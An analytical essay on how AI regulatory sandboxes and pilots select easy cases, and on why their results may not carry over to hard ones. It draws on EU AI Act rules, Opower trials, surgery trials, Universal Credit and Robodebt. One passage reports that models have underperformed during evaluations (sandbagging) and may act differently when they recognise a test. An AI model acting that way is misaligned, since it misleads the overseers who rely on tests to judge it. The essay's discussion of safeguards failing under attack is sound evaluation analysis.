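Uncertainty about the law can bring firms in as well as keep them out, so "never" is too strong. Allen herself cites a study by the law professor Doug Sarro of how Canadian regulators used sandbox tools to supervise crypto trading platforms. Firms in that industry have often disputed whether securities law covers them, and some platforms may have joined because they expected enforcement if they didn't. The Spanish applicants that failed to show their systems were high-risk had also volunteered for requirements that might not have applied to them.

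A sandbox also makes the industry look worse than it is when compliant firms stay out, and better than it is when firms that deny the law applies to them stay out. Nobody has counted either group, so the overall effect is unknown. For the highest-risk deployments, the firms that deny the law applies matter more because the regulator may have no other regular contact with them.

Allen adds that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing participants. This criticism applies less to the EU AI Act's sandboxes, because Article 58 requires transparent and fair criteria and a decision within three months, and Spain published its reasons for each rejection. Outsiders should therefore find it easier to check whether the criteria favour easy cases, although even transparent criteria can favour them.

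### What organisers can handle

Sandboxes need a lot of staff because the regulator has to give each firm individual attention. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources required. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

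AI widens the range of expertise required. Ahern expects authorities to need people who understand the technology, health and safety, ethics and fundamental rights, and who can work with other regulators. A tool that ranks emergency calls might involve a health regulator, a data protection authority and an equality body as well as the sandbox's own staff.

Suppose a sandbox has 6,000 hours of staff time a year. It could supervise 12 simple products for 500 hours each or three difficult ones for 2,000 hours each. If ministers judge the programme by the number of companies it helps, its managers will choose the 12 simple ones. The Act requires member states to provide sufficient resources but does not set an amount.

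Staff shortages are likely to keep out complicated products more than dangerous ones. Martin Ebner, a lawyer in Vienna, tells Hodge that queues form especially for complex AI systems and those that span sectors. A dangerous product with one clear purpose could still get in, as crowd facial recognition did in Spain.

Ebner also says that authorities look for products that are ready and testable. According to Ahern, the OECD recommends sandboxes mainly for products at levels 7 to 9 of a nine-level scale of technological readiness. Level 7 means roughly that a prototype works in its intended setting. This threshold is reasonable because regulators may learn little about a finished product by testing an early prototype. A mature product can be as dangerous as an immature one, so selecting for readiness does not in itself favour low-stakes products. But it can leave a whole category empty, as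 it did for migration and asylum in Spain.

The requirement that a case be testable is more likely to exclude serious risks. Su advises firms to ask whether they can limit a test's users, region, transactions or duration and still learn something useful about the real business. This may be impossible if a harm occurs once in a million uses or appears only when many organisations rely on the same system. Software that sorts children into schools could affect their education for ten years, and a six-month test would reveal very little of that effect. An organiser who wants clear results within the programme's budget has good reason to choose a different case.

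### What organisers have to gain and lose

Governments also want sandboxes to attract business. Ahern writes that member states that open one early hope partly to become a good place to launch AI products, and she expects the sandboxes to compete for applicants. Article 57 lists five aims, including legal certainty, faster market access, innovation and learning about regulation. The authorities must also help to identify risks, but they must use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation.

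The benefits to business are easier to show. Allen lists four successes that the FCA reported in its 2017 review of its sandbox. Three (faster launches, better access to finance and more products tested) mainly benefit the innovators. Hodge adds that at least 40% of the firms that completed tests in the first group received investment during or after them. If tests showed that half the products in a sandbox were too dangerous to sell, the regulator might learn more, but the sandbox would look like a failure by these measures.

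Fear of blame could have a similar effect. If a product injures someone during an official trial, journalists can easily find out who approved the trial. But if the regulator rejects the product and it injures someone two years later, few people will connect the injury with that decision.

There is little direct evidence that this fear affects which applicants are admitted. According to Allen, Sarro found that Canadian regulators mostly acted on risks that resembled familiar ones, or after harm to consumers had drawn public attention to the regulators' apparent inaction. That suggests regulators respond to criticism, but the finding is about how they supervise companies, not how they select pilot participants. An organiser worried about blame could also admit a high-stakes product and restrict the test, as the AI Airlock did, instead of rejecting the product. An organiser who cared only about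 the patients might do the same, so we can't infer the motive from the restrictions.

Once a regulator has chosen firms for a pilot, it has a stake in their success. Allen warns that it can become their "cheerleader", a word she takes from an earlier paper by Ahern. It may also come to see the technology as the firms do, because they supply most of its information and the technology is hard to judge independently. Wanting those firms to succeed may also make it reluctant to share what it learns with regulators running rival trials.

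This should affect the results more than it affects the choice of participants, because it would make regulators slow to suspend a test or publicise a failure. It could also affect selection if officials expect to be judged on a firm's success and so choose one that is likely to succeed. Allen's evidence comes largely from finance, and nobody has measured the effect in AI sandboxes.

The rules on publication could make the problem worse. Under Article 57, an exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree, so either can keep an embarrassing result private. Authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, and the full reports must cover incidents and lessons learned. Readers may therefore learn that something went wrong, but not which product failed or why.

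Competition between countries could also weaken scrutiny. Ahern expects some developers to choose the sandbox they think will be most lenient, which gives authorities a reason to ask less of applicants. If she is right, the riskiest products will end up in the sandboxes with the least scrutiny. Nobody can check this yet, because only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

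### When keeping a case out is right

Some exclusions protect people who would otherwise bear the risk of an experiment. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a firm that tests a high-risk system outside a sandbox must normally get informed consent from the test subjects, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Article 61 requires that they consent freely and before the test begins. The firm must also protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Recital 141 justifies these conditions by the tests' possible consequences for individuals.

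Some of the highest-risk deployments can't meet these conditions. Someone having a heart attack can't read a consent form before an AI system ranks the emergency call, and if the ranking delays an ambulance by an hour, nobody can undo the delay. A firm could run the software alongside a human dispatcher whose decision is always final. That would show how often the two disagree, but not how dispatchers behave once they start to rely on the software.

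Under a limited exception for police tools, a firm can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the firm must delete their personal data afterwards. Because such a test cannot lead to a wrongful arrest, it is much safer for the public, but it also leaves out the most serious thing that could go wrong.

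In a sandbox, the authority and the firm agree on the safeguards for any real-world test, and their plan includes the testing plan under Article 60 of the EU AI Act where that applies. Lawmakers can change some of the limits on testing. Article 60, as amended in 2026, also covers some products that EU safety law regulates, and Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for a further group, which includes vehicles. But even if the law permits more tests, it is still wrong to put someone in serious danger without their agreement.

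Official secrecy can be justified too. The EU database has a non-public section to keep details of police, migration and border systems from criminals, and this section also covers tests of those systems under Article 60. Public records will therefore show few police tests even if the police are running many, so some of the cases that appear to be missing may only be hidden.

Publishing the results can also be dangerous. A report that quotes the prompt used to make a chatbot explain how to produce a poison would help others get the same instructions. Even a general description of a weakness could help attackers if the developer has not fixed it. The danger depends on what a finding would let someone do, so it does not justify the firm's veto over exit reports, which also covers results that are merely embarrassing.

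### Which causes better design could remove

Organisers could remove or weaken several of these causes. They could keep sandbox findings from enforcement staff unless there is an immediate danger, so that a firm with something to fix would risk less by disclosing it. More inspections outside the sandbox would reduce the advantage of staying away. A government could reserve staff time for difficult cases and judge the programme by the faults it finds rather than the number of firms it admits. It could also have one group of officials help the firms and another evaluate them, and make a public summary of the results a condition of entry. That condition might deter some firms, so organisers would have to weigh a fuller public record against the loss of those participants.

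Sandbox design alone won't reach a firm that denies the law applies to it. A regulator would need legal powers to demand information or inspect the product, and enough staff to use them.

Consent and secrecy will still limit what a pilot can do, but they don't have to prevent all testing. A firm can run emergency software on recordings of past calls if the law allows it. Reviewers with security clearance can examine a police system and publish its error rates without revealing how it chooses suspects. Testers of a dangerous chatbot can publish the number and severity of its failures and share the exact prompts only with the developer and people who need them to check the repair.

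## Why can results from easy cases mislead about hard ones?

Even a well-designed programme will leave out some hard cases, so regulators will have to judge those partly from results on easier ones. Whether they can do so depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for cases outside the study. For example, a chatbot that leaks nothing during a month of polite questions may still leak when someone attacks it.

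*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of use as part of any claim about how well an AI system works. Tests of a self-driving car, for example, cover particular roads, weather and traffic, and a claim about other conditions needs further evidence. Economists and medical researchers face the same problem when they want to extend a successful trial to new places, and they have worked out what has to be true for the result to hold there.

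### Two conditions for carrying a result over

The economics paper *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) sets out when researchers can apply a programme's trial results to people outside the trial. The programme's effect on a person is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. A sound trial gives the average effect among the people studied. Two more conditions must hold before researchers can apply that average to a different group.

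Once they have accounted for measured differences, being in the study must be unrelated to the size of the effect. Allcott calls this external unconfoundedness:

D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X

D is 1 for someone in the study and 0 for someone outside it. Y(1) is the outcome with the programme, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and X is the set of characteristics the researchers measured. The symbol ⊥ means "is unrelated to", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same". In words, people in the study benefit just as much as people outside it with the same measured characteristics.

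Suppose a regulator tests a new rule for reporting AI incidents in 20 hospitals that volunteered. The volunteers may be larger than most hospitals, but the regulator can adjust for size if it recorded it. If the volunteers also have more conscientious managers, the rule works better under such managers, and nobody measured conscientiousness, the pilot is likely to overstate how well the rule would work in other hospitals.

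The other condition is overlap, which NIST's chatbot pilot lacked because it included no real secrets:

0 < P(D = 1 | X = x) < 1

Overlap means that every kind of case had some chance of being in the study and some chance of being left out. A trial in hospitals lacks overlap with ambulance services, because no ambulance service could have been in it.

If both conditions hold, the researchers can work out the effect in the group they care about, which Allcott calls the target:

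average effect in the target = sum over all kinds of case of (share of that kind in the target × average effect on that kind in the study)

Many AI pilots measure how often a safeguard works instead of how much difference it makes. In those pilots, the same two conditions apply to the safeguard's success rate.

Researchers who run a trial at a single site have to assume that the next site would respond identically, which Allcott considers rarely plausible. Repeating the trial at many sites can help because researchers then only have to assume that the differences between sites average out, as they would if the sites were picked at random. Ten similar sites that volunteered do not provide this benefit.

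### A safeguard that works nine times in ten

In this invented example, a safeguard screens a chatbot's answers. A "case" is an occasion when the chatbot would do harm without the safeguard. The safeguard stops 90% of cases in ordinary use and 30% of those where someone is attacking the system.

In the pilot, 95% of cases come from ordinary use, so the organisers report that the safeguard stops

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%

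After launch, only 40% of cases come from ordinary use, and the safeguard stops

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 30% = 54%

The share of harmful answers that get through has risen from 13% to 46%, even though the safeguard has not changed and the organisers reported their result honestly.

The organisers can correct the pilot's figure if they recorded which cases were attacks. Suppose the safeguard stopped 855 of 950 ordinary cases and 15 of 50 attacks. The organisers calculate the two success rates separately and combine them in the proportions expected after launch, 60% attacks and 40% ordinary cases, which gives 54%. This is called reweighting, because it counts each attack 12 times and each ordinary case 0.42 times. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes the same correction for tests of AI systems, based on how often each class of case appears in the tests and how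 often it is expected to appear in use.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 60% of its weight now comes from 50 attacks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 62%. In a pilot of 200 cases with only ten attacks, it would run from about 37% to 71%, which is too wide for most decisions.

The organisers also need to know how common attacks will be. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that specifying a distribution of future interactions does not establish that real interactions will follow it. This is especially true of attacks, since the attackers decide how many to make. The organisers could report results for a range of attack rates. If attacks made up 20% of cases, the safeguard would stop 78% of all cases, and if they made up 80%, it would stop 42%.

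### When the pilot contains no attacks

If the pilot included no attacks, it would show a success rate of 90%, and reweighting could not correct that figure because nobody would have measured the success rate on attacks. After launch, ordinary cases make up 40% of the total and contribute 36 percentage points to the overall success rate (0.40 × 90%). Attacks make up the other 60% and could contribute anywhere from 0 to 60 points. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 96%, and testing another million ordinary cases would not narrow that range.

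*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) shows that when a study leaves out part of its target, neither later adjustment nor more detailed records can correct the resulting error. The two factors in this error are how much of the target is missing and how much the effect differs in the missing part. In the invented example, 60% of the target is missing and the success rates differ by 60 points, so the error is 0.6 × 60 = 36 points, the gap between the reported 90% and the true 54%.

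The people running such a pilot would not know how much the success rates differ, but they could ask how large the difference would have to be to change the decision. If the regulator requires the safeguard to stop 75% of all cases, the safeguard has to stop at least 65% of attacks. The regulator can then ask security experts whether that is believable. Huang develops tools for this kind of reasoning, which show how much a decision depends on the missing evidence but do not supply it.

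Huang's example is a cash grant programme in northern Uganda. The government invited poor and unemployed young adults to propose a business or a course of training, screened the applications, and chose at random which of the remaining groups would get the money. Two years later, the recipients had received about 337 more hours of vocational training than the others. When Huang reweighted the results to match the rest of the region on characteristics such as age, gender, education and possessions, the estimate fell to 207 hours.

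Even the lower figure may be wrong for people who would never have applied. Everyone in the experiment was motivated enough to fill in a form, so measuring their motivation precisely would not show how the grant affects less motivated people. AI sandboxes have the same limitation, because every firm in them applied.

The cases in a pilot can also differ from later cases that have the same label. Suppose the 50 attacks came from volunteers who gave up after ten minutes, while the attackers after launch persist for weeks. If the organisers recorded both as "attacks", reweighting would still give 54%, and the figure would look well founded even though the pilot's attacks were easier to stop. That difference would violate the condition that being in the study is unrelated to the outcome. Recording the attackers' persistence would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the pilot would still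 have no persistent attackers.

### Failures too rare to see

A pilot may see no serious failures simply because they are rare. If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of one, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

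Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived this limit for small trials of new medical treatments. For 17 trials, the number of applications in Singapore's pilot, the limit is about 16%. Even if almost one in six such applications failed seriously, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no serious failures in 17. The true rate may well be much lower, but 17 results can't establish that.

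For more than about 30 trials, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the simpler rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

| Trials without a serious failure | Highest rate compatible with them at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 17 | About 1 in 6 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 million | About 1 in 10 million |

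Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. That may be enough for a tool that recommends films, but not for one that answers millions of medical questions.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand conversations in one hospital may give a good estimate of how the software handles that hospital's patients. But if the software fails only with a certain kind of record system, and this hospital uses a different one, the 3,000 conversations count as a single trial for that fault.

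Testers can miss failures, too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked when a study reports no harmful events. If testers notice only half of serious failures, they need about 6,000 apparently clean trials to support the same conclusion as 3,000 with perfect detection.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to AI. She objects to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, but her figures show that a clean result, in which no prompt produces harmful output, is good evidence about common harms and almost no evidence about rare ones. She considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench benchmark, and compares whether the model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that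 rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 1.03.

She also shows how much more a well-chosen hard test can reveal. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A tester using ordinary prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate would need about 4,400 clean results to learn as much. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate.

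Forecasting can get more out of a limited number of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than simply counting failures. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts give more information about rare failures than a run of tests without failures does, but they assume that later queries will be of the same kind as those tested. They can't be expected to anticipate an attacker who invents a new kind of query.

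The other method estimates the chance of meeting a type of failure that testers have not seen before. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six types of failure turned up once each in 2,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new type is about 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that a developer can check after every test and use to decide when to stop. The paper extends the limit to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use in a known way. The limit doesn't account for how bad a new failure would be, so a developer could stop testing once the limit is low and still encounter a disaster.

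### Opower's first ten sites

Selection can mislead researchers even when they have large samples and many sites. The American company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters comparing their electricity use with that of neighbours in similar homes and giving tips for saving energy. At almost every supplier, Opower chose at random which households received them, so the trials were sound in themselves. Allcott studied 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households.

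Allcott used detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict how much the letters would reduce electricity use, on average, at the next 101. The letters had reduced use by about 1.7% at the early sites, and the actual average at the later sites was 1.26%. Allcott adjusted for measured differences in two ways. Reweighting overpredicted the later average by 0.41 percentage points, and a method that assumed a straight-line relationship overpredicted it by 0.66 points, so the predictions were about 33% and 52% too high. If the programme had gone nationwide, errors of this size would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

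The linear adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved more than other homes at the early sites, and they were three times as common at the later sites, so the adjustment raised the expected savings to about 1.9%. But the later sites also differed in ways that the household data did not capture, and those differences reduced the savings by more than electric heating increased them.

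Allcott found several reasons for the pattern. Richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and people there responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers saved less, perhaps because they took less notice of their supplier. Within a single supplier's area, managers often started with the heaviest users, who could save the most, before moving on to lighter users.

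The bias in these trials came from reasonable decisions by people trying to make the programme succeed, not from manipulation. According to Opower's president, the founders approached between 50 and 100 suppliers and went ahead with those that agreed, and neither side knew much about how the effects would vary. Starting with heavy users was a sensible way to spend a limited budget. AI sandboxes similarly favour products that are ready and firms that are well prepared.

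Both conditions seem to have failed. Of the 101 later sites, 61 were outside the range of the early ones on a combined measure of supplier characteristics, and predictions for those sites had larger errors. The supplier characteristics that Allcott measured explained less than a third of the decline over time, which suggests that unmeasured differences mattered too. In his comparison, a random sample of sites predicted the overall average, 1.31%, better than the same number of early volunteers.

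Extrapolating from the early sites still worked better than estimating the effect at a site without a randomised comparison. The Opower results therefore support choosing sites more carefully, not giving up on controlled trials.

Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Allcott notes that an organisation willing to try something new may already have many similar programmes, so one more adds little. Similarly, an AI pilot full of careful companies could underestimate the benefit of outside testing, because these companies have already fixed the faults that a tester would find at other companies.

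### Surgery outside the best hospitals

Two large American trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, found that it reduced the risk of stroke. The trials accepted only hospitals and surgeons that had experience with the operation and low death rates. Allcott reports that use of the operation nearly doubled after the results came out.

Wennberg and colleagues (1998) examined what happened in ordinary practice, using the records of all 113,300 Medicare patients who had the operation outside federal hospitals in 1992 and 1993. Medicare is the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people.

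| Setting | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| The two trials | 0.1% and 0.6% |
| Medicare patients at the 86 trial hospitals | 1.4% |
| Other hospitals, many operations | 1.7% |
| Other hospitals, average number of operations | 1.9% |
| Other hospitals, few operations | 2.5% |

The choice of hospital cannot explain the gap between the trials and Medicare patients at the same hospitals. The trials selected patients as well as hospitals, so the gap probably reflects differences between the people who had the operation. Sicker patients may also explain part of the differences between hospitals. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Wennberg and colleagues estimated that the risk of death was 43% lower at trial hospitals than at hospitals that performed few of the operations. It was 15% lower than at the busiest non-trial hospitals, with a confidence interval that reached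 down to zero.

The operation can cause the strokes and deaths it is meant to prevent, so a higher death rate can cancel out its benefit. For some patients at some hospitals, drug treatment might have been better. A doctor who relied on the trials alone would have had trouble seeing this, because the trials had excluded the hospitals where it was most likely to be true. The FDA's precertification pilot, which chose software companies partly for their record of excellence, had a similar limitation.

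### Three ways a result fails to transfer

A pilot's result can fail to carry over because real use has a different mix of cases, because the pilot lacked a whole kind of case, or because the mechanism has changed, so that the same kind of case now turns out differently. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate similar causes when a predictive model gets worse in a new setting:

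total loss of performance = loss from more of the hard but familiar cases + loss from a changed relationship + loss from unfamiliar cases

One model was trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its predictions were correct for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the types the model already often got wrong. People of the same age and education might have different chances of having a job in the two states. Or Maryland might have types of people who were rare in West Virginia. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so the drop in accuracy alone is not enough to choose one.

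| What went wrong | In the invented example | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of cases | The pilot reports 87%, but the safeguard stops 54% after launch | Reweighting, if the pilot recorded enough attacks |
| Missing kind of case | The pilot reports 90%, and the true figure is anywhere from 36% to 96% | Tests that include attacks |
| Changed mechanism | Reweighting gives 54%, but attackers adapt and the figure falls to 42% | New measurements after the change |

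The last row assumes that attackers learn from each other until the safeguard stops only 10% of attacks, which gives 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 10% = 42%. The pilot included attacks, and the organisers reweighted them correctly. Their estimate was right at launch and became wrong because attackers adapted to the safeguard.

Oversight can itself change how people behave. An audit might catch 80% of faults during a pilot but fewer once companies learn what the auditors check. A human reviewer may check every recommendation carefully for a month, find few errors, and then start approving recommendations without reading them. A firm that wants a regulator's goodwill may cooperate more during a pilot than it does later.

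Results can also mislead because an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models in experiments have underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the test environment. If the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the model will probably have the same suspicion when a real user sets that task, so the test may still represent real use. Clues in the test environment are a more serious problem because they will be absent after launch.

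Sometimes conditions change for reasons unrelated to the study. The neck operation became less valuable as drug treatment improved. *Comparative effectiveness of carotid endarterectomy* found that for patients without symptoms, the reduction in strokes from early surgery was less than half that seen in trials 20 years earlier. In the trial reported in *CREST 2* (2026), patients without recent symptoms received intensive medical treatment, either alone or with the operation. Within four years, 3.7% of those who had the operation and 5.3% of those who had medical treatment alone suffered a stroke or death counted by the trial, a difference that was not statistically significant. A result about an AI system could become outdated much faster. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings about one version of a model may not apply to another.

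It can be hard to tell a missing kind of case from a changed mechanism. Cai and colleagues can measure a changed relationship only among cases that are common in both settings. If a pilot had no attacks and the safeguard performs badly under attack after launch, nobody can tell whether it was always weak or attackers found a way around it.

### What easy cases can teach

Results from volunteers sometimes apply to people who didn't volunteer. Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, re-examined an experiment at a Chinese call centre, where about half the workers volunteered to work from home and the researchers chose at random which eligible volunteers could. The volunteers had longer commutes and were more likely to have children. Adjusting for measured differences raised the estimated improvement in job performance slightly, from 0.271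 to 0.289 on the study's scale. For the benefit to disappear across the whole eligible workforce, the total bias would have to be nearly 15 times as large as the bias from measured differences, and in the opposite direction. That seems unlikely, because the measured differences include the obvious reasons for wanting to work from home. But the calculation assumes that every type of worker had some chance of volunteering, so it could not show whether results from a pilot that excluded attackers would apply to a deployment that faced them.

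An easy case is informative about hard ones when the question being studied does not depend on what makes them hard. A pilot with harmless office software can show that companies misunderstand a form, that two auditors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, or that a log leaves out information an investigator needs. These problems are likely to recur with dangerous systems, and some, such as the trouble NIST's annotators had in judging answers, will probably be worse.

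Drafting a contract or setting up secure access may take about as long for any product, but testing may take longer for a dangerous use, which often requires scarce experts and more trials. An easy pilot therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the administrative work a hard one would involve, but probably too low an estimate of the rest.

Small pilots are also likely to reveal common faults. If a fault affects one application in five, a pilot with 17 independent applications has about a 98% chance of including at least one that has it. Carter and Woolson give a medical example in which up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a treatment meant to protect their hearing and none loses any, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with that treatment is below 31%. That result is enough to justify a larger trial, but it is far from showing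 that the treatment is safe.

Failures in easy cases often predict results in hard cases better than successes do. An attacker can type anything an ordinary user can, so if a safeguard lets through 60% of harmful answers in ordinary use, a determined attacker should be able to get at least that share through. This holds only if the attacker faces the same safeguard and wants the same kind of information. Then a regulator can reject a safeguard based on an easy test, but would need harder tests to approve it.

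## What has relying on easy trials cost?

A regulator that relies too heavily on an easy trial risks four problems. The approved system may harm people. Officials may have false confidence in it, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The regulator may write rules that suit the cases in the trial but fit later ones badly. Everyone may also lose time, because the hard questions will still be unanswered when the trial ends.

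One of these costs can occur without the others. In the invented example of the chatbot safeguard, the organisers expected 130 of every 1,000 harmful answers to get through after launch, and 460 did. The difference of 330 measures their false confidence.

Relying on the pilot also caused harm if the regulator would have postponed the launch after seeing the correct figure, because a delay would have prevented harmful answers. If the regulator would have approved the launch anyway, the same 460 answers would have reached users.

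An easy trial causes harm if a harder trial, or no trial, would have prevented that harm. Often the problem has another source and the trial only fails to catch it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so deciding whether a trial caused a problem or just missed it takes judgement. The best-documented cases come from welfare systems and finance, where auditors and scholars have had years to examine what followed a trial.

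### Universal Credit's simplest claimants

The UK government created Universal Credit to replace six working-age benefits with a single monthly payment. In 2012–13 the six benefits cost £67 billion and covered 13 million claims. The Department for Work and Pensions began a trial called the pathfinder in April 2013 and planned to start taking all new out-of-work claims that October.

The first plan for the pathfinder was demanding. According to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013), a report by the body that audits government spending for Parliament, the department then removed nearly everything difficult from it:

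| | 2011 plan | 2012 plan | April 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Four | Four | One |
| Unemployed people seeking work | Included | Included | Included |
| Claims involving illness, rent or tax credits | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Couples and other difficult cases | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Reporting a change of circumstances | Online | By telephone | By telephone |
| Calculating gross income | Automatic | Automatic | By hand |

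Claimants in the Universal Credit pathfinder had to be single, childless and fit for work. They also needed a bank account and could not be carers, homeless or in temporary accommodation. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Pathfinder evaluation* (2014) adds that the initial rules focused on people who did not own their homes. By the end of July 2013, the pathfinder had grown to four sites and received about 1,000 claims.

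The excluded claimants were those for whom combining six benefits is hard. A couple with a child, a rented flat and irregular wages might have received several of the old payments, each with its own rules, while a single jobseeker with no children might have received only one.

The pathfinder still had complicated cases, because people who joined with a simple claim could later have a child or find work. The Major Projects Authority, which reviewed large government projects, had warned in February 2013 that the pathfinder could not handle such changes or complex cases automatically. Staff would have to process them by hand, so the department could not extend the system to large numbers of people.

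Checks for fraud had the same weakness. The software could not identify potentially fraudulent claims, so staff made several manual checks on claims and payments. That was possible with 1,000 claims, but the auditors judged it would be neither feasible nor adequate nationally. The department had been counting on saving £1.2 billion a year from fewer overpayments.

The department postponed the national launch of Universal Credit and added six more sites, which also took only the simplest claims. Its 2011 business case had expected 1.1 million claimants by April 2014. In October 2014 there were 17,850, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2014). At that point the department planned to have 7 million claimants by December 2019, although it had originally meant to finish moving people onto the benefit in October 2017.

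The main consequence here was delay. The department estimated in December 2012 that taking three months longer to move people from the old benefits would reduce its savings by £240 million.

The easy trial caused only part of that delay. The auditors criticised the department for its over-ambitious timetable, weak control of suppliers and lack of a detailed plan for how the benefit would work. Reviewers had also found a "good news" reporting culture in the programme team. The department narrowed the pathfinder after these problems had begun, partly to avoid disrupting its operations. Paying families through unfinished software could have been much worse for them than waiting.

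However, preparing even this limited trial took attention away from the harder task of launching nationally. By late 2012 the department had largely stopped developing systems for the national launch and was concentrating on short-term solutions for the pathfinder. An organisation with a fixed launch date and too few staff may divert work in the same way whenever it runs a trial on simplified cases. The department also wrote off £34 million of its new IT, but the pathfinder's share of that loss is unclear.

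There is less evidence of false confidence, since reviewers had described the pathfinder's limits before it opened. One result could still have encouraged it, because more than 90% of new claims began online, against a target of 50%. Those claimants were unemployed single people with bank accounts, and a homeless claimant or someone too ill to work may find an online form much harder to complete.

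Other results were more useful. The sites were receiving and using current earnings data from the tax authority, which Universal Credit would need for every kind of claimant, so the department could learn whether that connection worked without enrolling any families.

### Robodebt's pilot

Australia's Robodebt scheme did much more direct harm. It compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records and demanded repayment if the two did not match. People who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, dates the scheme's pilot to early 2015 and its end to late 2019.

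Robodebt often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. This estimate is accurate for someone with a steady wage but can be badly wrong for a casual worker. A pilot limited to people with steady jobs would therefore have hidden the error, so Robodebt can look like an example of an easy trial that caused harm.

The known criticisms do not support that conclusion. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), the acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, said that better project planning, system testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems with the online version. His criticism is about how the department built and introduced the system, and it is not evidence that the pilot had selected people with simple work histories.

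The scheme also had a legal fault, because the law did not allow the government to establish a debt from averaged income alone. Officials could have discovered this without including casual workers in the pilot, by asking a lawyer about the first debt they calculated that way.

The pilot failed to prevent the harm, but there is no good reason to think easy cases caused it. Even a pilot full of difficult cases helps only if officials are willing to stop the project because of what they find, as Amsterdam did with a model for detecting welfare fraud.

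### Rules that outlasted a sandbox

Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes to develop their approach to platforms for buying, selling and storing cryptoassets. The platforms had a reason to apply because broad prohibitions in existing law covered what they did. Regulators let them operate by waiving or changing rules for one firm at a time.

Such waivers are supposed to be temporary, until general rules replace them. Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found that Canada's regulators kept using individual waivers long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. When he wrote, 19 platforms were operating under these waivers.

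The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation, and they did not always match what regulators expected in practice. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins (cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value), although their public statements suggested that this breached the terms.

The arrangement continues at some firms. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions*, a list that the regulators stopped updating in December 2023, describes the sandbox as "former", but Newton's *Crypto Asset Statement* (2026) says the platform relies on an exemption granted on 25 March 2026.

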